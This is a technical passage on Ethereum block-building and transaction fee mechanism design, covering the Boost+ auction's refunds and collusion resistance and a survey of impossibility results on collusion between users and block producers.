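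3. The mechanism calculates a refund for each of these bundles. The refund is the total bid in the baseline block minus the highest total the other bids could have reached if the mechanism had ignored this one.
4. The builders' programs each produce a block and a bid. The highest bid wins, and the baseline block counts as a bid equal to its total value.
5. A winning builder collects the bids in its block and pays the larger of the baseline block's value and the second-highest builder's bid.
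6. The mechanism adds the conflict-free bundles to the winning block and refunds their bids in full. The proposer gets what is left after all refunds.

With bundles 1 and 2, the best block puts bundle 2 first, for a total of 50 + 100 = 150. Without bundle 1's bid, the best total is 80, so bundle 1 gets a refund of 70 and pays 30. Without bundle 2's bid, the best total is 100, so bundle 2 gets a refund of 50 and pays nothing. The proposer receives 30.

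Suppose that in a larger block the baseline reaches 100, the refunds add up to 40, and two builders bid 112 and 105. The first builder wins, pays 105 and keeps 7. The proposer gets 105 − 40 = 65. The builders are in a second-price auction with a reserve price equal to the baseline block's value, so bidding truthfully is a dominant strategy for each. As in any second-price auction for one item, a builder gains nothing by bidding under several names.

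Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy for searchers whenever the baseline algorithm always produces the winning block. This requires that the set of blocks the baseline considers does not depend on the bids. Otherwise, a searcher could misreport to change which blocks are considered, as well as which one is chosen. Zhang, Yang and colleagues had to write a new building program because the existing ones they knew of use bids to decide which blocks to try.

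### Why the refunds come from the baseline

Zhang, Yang and colleagues explain why calculating refunds from the program that actually wins would invite collusion between a builder and a searcher. Suppose two bundles compete for the same opportunity and bid 10 and 7. The baseline block is worth 10, the first bundle gets a refund of 3, and the proposer receives 7.

Now suppose the first searcher's partner submits a copy of the baseline algorithm that bids 10.01. If the builder could also report its block's value without each bundle, it could claim that its block would be worth only 0.01 without the first bundle. The refund would then be 10. The builder would break even, collecting 10, paying 10.01 and getting 0.01 back. The searcher would get the opportunity for nothing, and the proposer would receive nothing.

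Basing refunds on the baseline prevents this, because no builder controls the baseline. But if the baseline leaves out a bundle that the winning builder includes, the bundle gets no refund and the searcher pays the full bid. The searcher then faces a first-price auction and has a reason to bid less than the bundle is worth.

### Why conflict-free bundles gain nothing from integration

A searcher can still integrate with a builder in Boost+, even though every program runs on the same bundles. Each block includes the address that collects its fees, and a bundle can check that address and do nothing unless it belongs to a particular builder. Hiding the address would not help, because the builder could signal to the bundle through the order of transactions. Zhang, Yang and colleagues therefore tried to make integration unprofitable rather than impossible.

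Their Theorem 7 concerns a conflict-free bundle worth v to its owner. Let V be the value of the block that a builder can make from the bundles that do conflict, and let h be the highest rival bid. Neither V nor h depends on what the searcher does, because the mechanism keeps conflict-free bundles out of every program's input. If the searcher hides nothing and both are truthful, their joint utility is

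$$v + \max(V - h,\; 0).$$

Under any other plan, the pair gets v + V − h if the builder wins. If the builder loses, the pair gets v when the bundle is open to everyone and nothing when it is hidden. None of these is more than the pair gets by being truthful.

Take the bundle worth 5 from the first example, and suppose that A and B can build blocks worth 10 and 9 from the other bundles, while the baseline can build one worth 8.

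- **With A.** If the searcher hides nothing, A wins and gains 1, the searcher gains 5, and together they have 6. If the searcher hides the bundle from everyone but A, they still have 6.
- **With B.** If the searcher hides nothing, B loses, the searcher gains 5, and together they have 5. If only B can use the bundle, B can bid up to 14 and win, but has to pay 10, which leaves the pair with 4.

### A posted price of zero

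A conflict-free bundle always goes into the block, and its owner gets the whole bid back. The owner in effect faces a posted price of zero, on top of the base fee that Ethereum charges every transaction. This fits the theorem that only posted prices resist coalitions whose members can pay one another. This pricing works only if the block has room for every bundle, which it usually does. In every month from January 2025 to June 2026, the median Ethereum block was less than half full.

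This protection comes at the proposer's expense. In the first example, the proposer received 12 when the searcher sent the bundle to both builders and 9 when the searcher integrated with A. Under Boost+, A pays 9, and the proposer receives at most 9 because refunds to any conflicting bundles come out of A's payment. The searcher and A together get 6, the same as they could have got by integrating under MEV-Boost, so they no longer have a reason to hide the bundle.

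If no bundles conflict, the proposer earns nothing. If all of them compete for one opportunity, the proposer gets the second-highest value, as in a second-price auction. Real blocks fall between these two cases. In one block worth 55.5 ETH, most of the value came from conflict-free transactions sent by Banana Gun, a trading bot on the messaging service Telegram whose users buy newly launched tokens. Boost+ would have refunded all the bids from those transactions.

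Zhang, Yang and colleagues argue that proposers might still adopt the system. In their model, a proposer either commits to the Boost+ block or also builds a block from any bundles that searchers send directly, then picks the more profitable of the two. Committing is an equilibrium when no bundles conflict, because the proposer earns zero either way, and also when all bundles conflict. The model doesn't include the alternative that proposers actually have, which is to stay with MEV-Boost. Rosenmayr and Samadi estimate that Ethereum's validators, who take turns as proposers, have earned $1.36 billion from transactions since the start of 2024.

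### How well the baseline builds blocks

The baseline algorithm puts bundles that conflict, directly or through other bundles, into the same group and solves each group separately. For groups of up to seven bundles, it tries every selection and order. For larger groups, it first tries shortcuts. If all the bundles in a group target the same opportunity, for example, only one can succeed, so the algorithm picks the highest bid. If no shortcut applies, it picks seven bundles by a rule that ignores their bids, tries every order of those seven, and discards the rest of the group.

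Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested it on 10,000 past blocks, using public transactions and the private bundles that searchers had sent to Flashbots, the company behind MEV-Boost. They compared it with three programs from Flashbots' open-source builder. The baseline made the most valuable block in 53.2% of cases. In the rest, it fell short of the best program by a median of 0.0033 ETH, or 8.6%.

However, the baseline was best for only about 5% of blocks worth more than 1 ETH. Such blocks tend to contain large groups, and the baseline discards profitable bundles that would have fitted. The test did not include the commercial builders' own programs, which may be better than the open-source ones, so the baseline might win even less often in a real contest.

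### Where the protection ends

Theorem 7 does not cover bundles that conflict with others, and this gap matters most where the baseline is weakest. Suppose the searcher's bundle worth 5 is in a large group and the baseline discards it, so its refund is zero. If A and B both include the bundle, A's block pays 13 and B's pays 12, as under MEV-Boost. A and the searcher can then again raise their joint gain from 3 to 6 by hiding the bundle from B.

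This leaves out many of the deals on record. Banana Gun's transactions did not conflict with anyone else's in about 37% of 10,000 randomly chosen blocks. Two of the four large payers that appear to work only with Titan are arbitrage traders, one of them Wintermute. Arbitrage traders often compete for the same price gaps, which makes their bundles conflict.

Searchers can also pay less by splitting their bundles. Suppose a bundle that bids 10 competes with a rival that bids 7, and so pays 7. If its owner can split it into two compatible halves that bid 5 each, removing either half still leaves a best total of 7. Each half then gets a refund of 3 and pays 2, for a total of 4. VCG package auctions are vulnerable to false names in the same way. Zhang, Yang and colleagues suggest giving priority to searchers with a good record, but leave the design to future work. Their analysis also assumes that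 the secure hardware can't be broken into.

They conjecture that no mechanism with competing builders can always choose the most valuable block, make truthful bidding a dominant strategy for both searchers and builders, leave no truthful participant worse off, and never need a subsidy. Their argument is based on an example with two transactions that bid 100 and 1, where one builder's program always includes the first and the other's always includes the second.

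The first program wins. To keep the builders truthful, the mechanism can charge the winner only the second-highest bid, which is 1. To keep the searchers truthful, it must refund the first transaction the value it adds, which is 100 − 1 = 99. The block is worth 99 more than the alternative only if both the searcher and the builder take part, so each is due the full 99. The mechanism collects 1 and owes 99, leaving it 98 short. Boost+ stays within its budget by basing refunds on the baseline alone. As a result, when a builder wins, truthful bidding is no longer guaranteed to be best for searchers whose bundles conflict.

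## Coalitions that include the seller

A posted price resists every coalition of bidders, but a bidder can still get a lower price by colluding with the seller. Suppose a blockchain's rules charge 5 for a place in the next block and pay the money to the block producer (on Ethereum, the proposer). A user who values a place at 3 would refuse. But if the producer privately promises to refund 3.50, the user pays only 1.50 on net and the producer keeps that 1.50, so each gains 1.50.

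In an ordinary sale, a side deal between the seller and a buyer would only be a discount. On a blockchain, the protocol sets the price and a different producer may run the sale for each block, so a producer has little reason to protect the price. *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Chung and Shi, 2021) adds that users and producers can make such deals binding with smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain that carry out an agreement automatically. Research on blockchain fees concentrates on deals between producers and users because users come and go, while the big producers are well known.

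If the protocol burns the 5, destroying it instead of paying it to the producer, the pair pays 5 for a place worth 3. They lose 2 together, so no side payment can make both better off. Burning half the price would not prevent the deal, because the pair would lose only 2.50 to burning and gain 0.50 overall.

### Ethereum's burned base fee

A transaction fee mechanism determines which transactions go into a block, what their users pay and how much of the money the block's producer keeps. Ethereum used a first-price auction until August 2021, when it adopted EIP-1559. For each transaction, the user now pays a base fee, which the protocol burns, and can add a tip, which the producer keeps.

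The protocol calculates the base fee from earlier blocks, so nobody can change the current base fee by changing the current block. The fee rises after a block that is larger than a target size and falls after a smaller one, by up to 12.5% either way. Blocks can be twice the target size, so there is usually room for everyone willing to pay the base fee. When there is, a tiny tip is enough to get in, and the base fee works as a posted price.

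*Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Roughgarden 2021) showed that neither a base fee nor burning works without the other. If the producer keeps any part of the base fee, private refunds become profitable. If the protocol burns part of the bids in a first-price auction without a base fee, users do better to pay the producer privately. *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain* (2020) describes such a deal, in which users bid zero on the blockchain and tell the producer separately what they would have bid. Instead of burning the base fee, the protocol could give it to the producers of later blocks, because the current producer still could not refund it.

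This protection fails when demand rises faster than the base fee. Suppose the fee is 5, one place is left, and two users value it at 20 and 8. They compete through tips, as in a first-price auction, so the user who values it at 20 does best to offer just over 8 in total instead of bidding truthfully.

Roughgarden also considered a version with a fixed tip, under which truthful bidding is still best. But the producer then earns the same from either user, and the rule may give the place to the one who values it at 8. The other user can pay the producer and that user to change this, which gives the three 12 more to share. Chung, Roughgarden and Shi (2024), in *Collusion-Resilience in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, counted 5,840 full blocks among the 256,595 that Ethereum produced between 1 January and 5 February 2024, or about 2.3%.

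### Off-chain agreements and side contracts

A fee rule should be strategyproof for users, assuming that the producer follows it. It should also be strategyproof for the producer, who must not gain by leaving out bids or adding fake ones. Second-price rules are not strategyproof for the producer. In Roughgarden's example, a block has three places, the bids are 10, 8 and 3, and everyone pays the lowest winning bid, so the producer earns 9. If the producer replaces the bid of 3 with a fake bid of 8, the two real users pay 8 each and the producer earns 16.

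Resistance to collusion with the producer has two standard definitions. Roughgarden's definition concerns an off-chain agreement (OCA), which specifies each user's bid, the transactions the producer will include, and a private payment between each user and the producer. A rule is OCA-proof if some bidding strategy meets the following conditions.

- The strategy turns each user's value into a bid and never makes a user pay more than their value.
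- Whatever the users' values, no off-chain agreement makes the producer and every user strictly better off than they are when all users follow the strategy and the producer follows the rule.

Roughgarden proved that this is equivalent to a simpler test. Leaving aside the producer's small costs, the outcome of the strategy must always give the largest possible value of

$$\sum_{t \in B} (v_t - q_t),$$

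where B is the set of transactions in the block, $v_t$ is the value of transaction t to its user, and $q_t$ is the amount the protocol burns. Payments to the producer cancel out because they stay within the group. The strategy does not have to be truthful. A first-price auction is OCA-proof because, if everyone bids half their value, the places still go to the users who value them most.

Chung and Shi call a rule c-side-contract-proof if no coalition of the producer and between one and c users can raise its joint utility by behaving dishonestly, whatever everyone else bids.

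Gafni and Yaish (2024), in *Barriers to Collusion-resistant Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, use a third-price auction to show that an OCA-proof auction need not be side-contract-proof. Suppose A, B and C value the only place in a block at 10, 7 and 4. If they bid truthfully, A wins and pays the producer 4. The combined payoff of the producer and all users is 10, the most possible, so the auction is OCA-proof. But if B bids 11, B wins and pays 4. This raises the combined payoff of B and the producer from 4 to 7, at A's expense, so the auction is not even 1-side-contract-proof. For truthful rules, side-contract-proofness implies OCA-proofness.

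Roughgarden compared several fee rules.

| Fee rule | Strategyproof for users | Strategyproof for the producer | OCA-proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price auction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Second-price auction | Nearly | No | Nearly |
| Ethereum's rule | If there is room for everyone | Yes | Yes |
| Ethereum's rule with a fixed tip | Yes | Yes | If there is room for everyone |

The second-price auction is only nearly strategyproof for users because a blockchain doesn't record losing bids, so the lowest winning bid has to set the price.

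### Why no rule works when space is scarce

Chung and Shi proved that if a rule is strategyproof for users and 1-side-contract-proof, the producer never earns anything. If block space is also limited, the rule can never give anyone a place in a block. Both theorems hold even if the rule burns payments or uses randomness. They assume that each user's value is a single number, that the rule ignores who the bidders are, that losers pay nothing, and that the producer receives no more than the users pay.

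The proof for rules without randomness begins like the proof that only posted prices resist bribes between bidders.

1. The producer takes the place of the bidder who pays the bribe. If one user's bid affected the producer's revenue, there would be a case in which the two could gain by changing that bid, so revenue cannot depend on it.
2. Lower all the bids to zero, one at a time. Revenue never changes, and it is zero at the end because nobody pays more than they bid. It was therefore zero at the start.
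3. Now suppose that space is limited and that, for some set of bids, a user who bids 8 gets a place. Add more users with a value of 9 than the block has places. At least one of them gets no place.
4. The producer can tell that user to bid 8, ignore all the other new users, and put this user in the place of the original bidder at 8. The user now gets a place for at most 8 and gains at least 1. The producer loses nothing, because revenue is always zero. The rule is therefore not 1-side-contract-proof.

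This left Roughgarden's weaker condition, OCA-proofness. Gafni and Yaish studied blocks with a single place and rules that use no randomness and treat all bidders alike. They found that such a rule is OCA-proof and strategyproof for users only if it is a second-price auction with a reserve price that the protocol burns. If the reserve is 5 and the values are 10, 7 and 4, the winner pays 7, the protocol burns 5 and the producer gets 2. The producer could raise that to 4.99 with a fake bid of 9.99. To remove this incentive, the winner's payment must depend only on the winner's own bid, as in a first-price auction, but then users have a reason to misreport their values. The only rule that is OCA-proof and strategyproof for both users and the producer never sells the place.

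Chung, Roughgarden and Shi extended this result to blocks with any limited number of places and to randomised rules, as long as the rule asks users to bid truthfully. Their argument is short for rules without randomness that must make collusion unprofitable when users bid truthfully. The places must go to the highest bidders, or the group could gain by having users swap bids. The amount burned can depend only on how many places the producer sells, or the group would choose bids that burn less. When enough users have high values, the block is therefore as full as the rule ever allows, and every winner pays the highest losing bid. The producer can then add a fake bid slightly above that losing bid and keep the extra money.

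Each condition matters. A second-price auction without burning is OCA-proof and strategyproof for users, but not for the producer. Chung and colleagues built an artificial rule that satisfies all three conditions by asking users to bid untruthfully. The rule works because the best bidding strategy for each user can differ from the best one for the group.

Gafni (2025), in *A Small Collusion is All You Need*, notes that the known impossibility results do not rule out every randomised rule if colluders cannot see the coin flips before they act. Gafni and Yaish had already shown that any such rule for one place would, in some cases, achieve at most 84.2% of the greatest possible utility.

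### Colluders who do not trust each other

These theorems assume that the producer knows the user's value. Ferreira, Gafni and Resnick (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Collusion-resistance via Posted Prices*, asked what happens if the colluders have to give each other a reason to be honest. Suppose the protocol's price is 10, the producer keeps the money, and a user values a place at 5. The producer offers a refund of 6 to anyone who claims that value, so the user gains 1 and the producer gains 4. But a user who values a place at 20 can also claim a value of 5 and get the refund, and the producer then earns 4 from that user instead of 10.

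The producer can avoid these lies by refunding 5 to everyone who values a place at 5 or more, which lowers the price to 5. The producer gains if this attracts enough additional users. If values are spread uniformly between 0 and 12, a price of 10 earns an average of 1.67 per user and a price of 5 earns 2.92, so both the producer and the users benefit.

Ferreira and colleagues therefore counted only contracts that give users and the producer no reason to cheat each other and leave each at least as well off on average. With a single bidder and no randomness, the rules that are strategyproof for both sides and resist such contracts are exactly the posted prices that are not too high. In the example, the highest such price is 6 if the producer keeps the full payment. Above 6, both sides gain from a discount. At 6 or below, a discount would cost the producer money, and a higher price would hurt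 the user.

Requiring the contract to benefit both sides on average allows more rules than before. Requiring only that it be free of cheating does not. The result does not cover several users competing for one place, which is the case that causes trouble on Ethereum.

### Making cheating costly or changing what users know

The impossibility theorems also assume that a fake or inflated bid costs nothing if it loses. On Bitcoin, users cannot withdraw a transaction once they have sent it, so a later block may include it and they would then have to pay for it. Chung and Shi designed a burning second-price auction that relies on this cost.

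Suppose a block has four places and the bids are 10, 7, 4 and 2. The top three transactions go through and pay 2 each, and the fourth is in the block only to set the price. The producer receives 2 and the protocol burns the other 4. If the producer persuades the fourth user to bid 3.50, the producer gets 1.50 more. But that user may then pay 3.50 in a later block for a transaction worth 2, and the loss of 1.50 would cancel the gain.

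This version resists deals with one user if cheaters expect to pay the full cost. To resist deals with c users when cheaters expect to pay only a fraction γ of the cost, the protocol confirms a fraction γ/c of the top bids, chosen at random, and gives the producer a share γ of the bids that set the price. With six top bids, c = 2 and γ = 1, three transactions go through. As γ approaches zero, the number falls to zero. Randomness is necessary here. Chung and Shi proved that no deterministic rule that ever confirms two transactions can be strategyproof for users and resist deals with two users, even if cheaters expect to pay the full cost.

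A designer can also require only that truthful bidding be best on average. Suppose three users compete for a single place, their values are spread uniformly between 0 and 12, and the winner pays two-thirds of their reported value. This reproduces the equilibrium of a first-price auction, so users have no reason to lie if they expect the others to be truthful. The producer cannot gain from fake bids, and the place goes to the user who values it most.

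With values of 10, 7 and 4, however, the producer and B can still gain at A's expense, because the producer would earn 6.67 from A, while a place for B is worth 7 to the pair. Gafni and Yaish report that a side-contract-proof rule also exists under this weaker idea of truthfulness, which they credit to *Bayesian Mechanism Design for Blockchain Transaction Fee Allocation* (2022). *What Can Cryptography Do For Decentralized Mechanism Design* (2022) examines whether cryptography can avoid the impossibility theorems, for example by having several producers compute the auction's result together so that none can change it alone.

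### Two users are enough

A designer might guard only against small deals, hoping that large ones are too hard to arrange, especially when blocks are only seconds apart. Gafni proved that if a rule treats bidders alike, breaks ties consistently, and never lets the producer and two users gain by colluding, then the producer and any number of users cannot gain either. So if a large deal is profitable under a rule that meets the first two conditions, there is always a profitable deal with at most two users, though possibly when users' values are different. Gafni also gives a fast method for finding this smaller deal.

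The proof breaks a large deal into steps in which only one user changes their bid, and shows that at least one step must be profitable. In that step, the user who changes the bid might lose 10 while three others gain 4 each, so no single beneficiary could cover the loss. Gafni therefore divides the change into smaller ones, until the loss is small enough for one beneficiary to cover.

Some rules resist every deal between the seller and one user but fail when the seller colludes with two. The theorem does not cover whether colluders can find or trust one another.

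### Surcharges instead of refunds

Burning the base fee removes the reason for private refunds, but it doesn't stop the producer from demanding an extra payment. *Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg, 2024) considers a producer who threatens to exclude anyone who does not pay a private entry fee. Suppose the base fee is 5, the block has room for everyone, and users' values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 12. If users believe the threat, the producer's best entry fee is 3.50, which earns about 1.02 per user. Users with values between 5 and 8.50 drop out.

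Charging users a fee off the blockchain does not violate either standard definition of collusion resistance, because the fee only moves money from users to the producer and does not increase their joint utility. Ganesh and colleagues therefore call a rule off-chain influence-proof if a producer who knows the distribution of users' values cannot raise expected revenue by running a separate auction or making demands off the blockchain.

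A second-price auction with encrypted bids passes this test. The producer sets a reserve price before anyone can read the bids, and the best reserve earns as much as any private auction could. But a producer and a user who trust each other can still collude. Ganesh and colleagues proved that no rule that ever sells a place can be strategyproof for users and the producer, off-chain influence-proof, and resistant to deals between the producer and a single user, even if space is unlimited.

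The reason is easiest to see with a posted price of 8 and the same distribution of values. To prevent entry fees, the protocol has to burn exactly 4. If the producer charged users a total of x, the average profit per user would be

$$(x - 4)\,\frac{12 - x}{12},$$

which is highest when x is 8. But if the protocol burns only 4, a user with a value of 6 can get a private refund, and the pair gains 2. Burning the full 8 would prevent this, but then the producer would do best to add an entry fee of 2.

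Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg (2025), in *Characterizing Off-Chain Influence Proof Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, found the general formula for the burn. They treat the producer as a customer who buys places from the protocol and pays the burn for them. To this customer, a place for a user with value v is worth v's virtual value, the extra revenue a seller can expect from serving that user. In the example, this is 2v − 12, or 4 when v is 8. A rule is off-chain influence-proof exactly when the customer would have no reason to misreport these values.

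The only rules that are also strategyproof for both sides and use neither randomness nor encryption are posted prices with such a burn. They require unlimited space and a protocol that knows the distribution of values. With limited space, a randomised rule can work if values have an upper limit. It gives the highest bidder the best chance of a place, the second-highest the next-best chance, and so on. Ganesh and colleagues consider it too complex to be practical.

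### Harming honest users for free

A user or producer who gains nothing from a lie may still hurt someone else by telling it. In a second-price auction, B can raise a losing bid from 7 to 9.99 at no cost, and A then pays 9.99. Zhang, Park and Wu (2026), in *Beyond Incentive Compatibility*, call a rule rational-harm-proof if nobody can make an honest participant worse off without also making themselves worse off. For coalitions, this differs from side-contract-proofness because the producer and a user may gain by colluding, as long as honest participants do not lose.

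Zhang and colleagues proved that, with limited space and a single producer, a rule can have any three of the following properties but not all four.

- It is strategyproof for users.
- It is strategyproof for the producer.
- The producer and one user cannot harm others without losing.
- The producer earns money.

A first-price auction lacks only the first property. An honest user who pays their full value gains nothing from winning, so a coalition cannot make that user worse off. A posted price paid to the producer, with a lottery when too many users accept, lacks only the third property, because the producer can give a place to a partner instead of an honest user without losing revenue. A rule with the first three properties pays the producer nothing and gives nobody a place when there are more bids than places.

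All four are possible if a committee of at least three producers uses cryptography to run the auction jointly and fewer than half of them are dishonest. Zhang and colleagues designed a randomised rule for this case that also stops individual users and dishonest producers from harming others without losing anything themselves. The rule must again be random, because in this setting any deterministic rule that is strategyproof for users and stops them from harming one another in this way must leave the block empty whenever users outnumber places.
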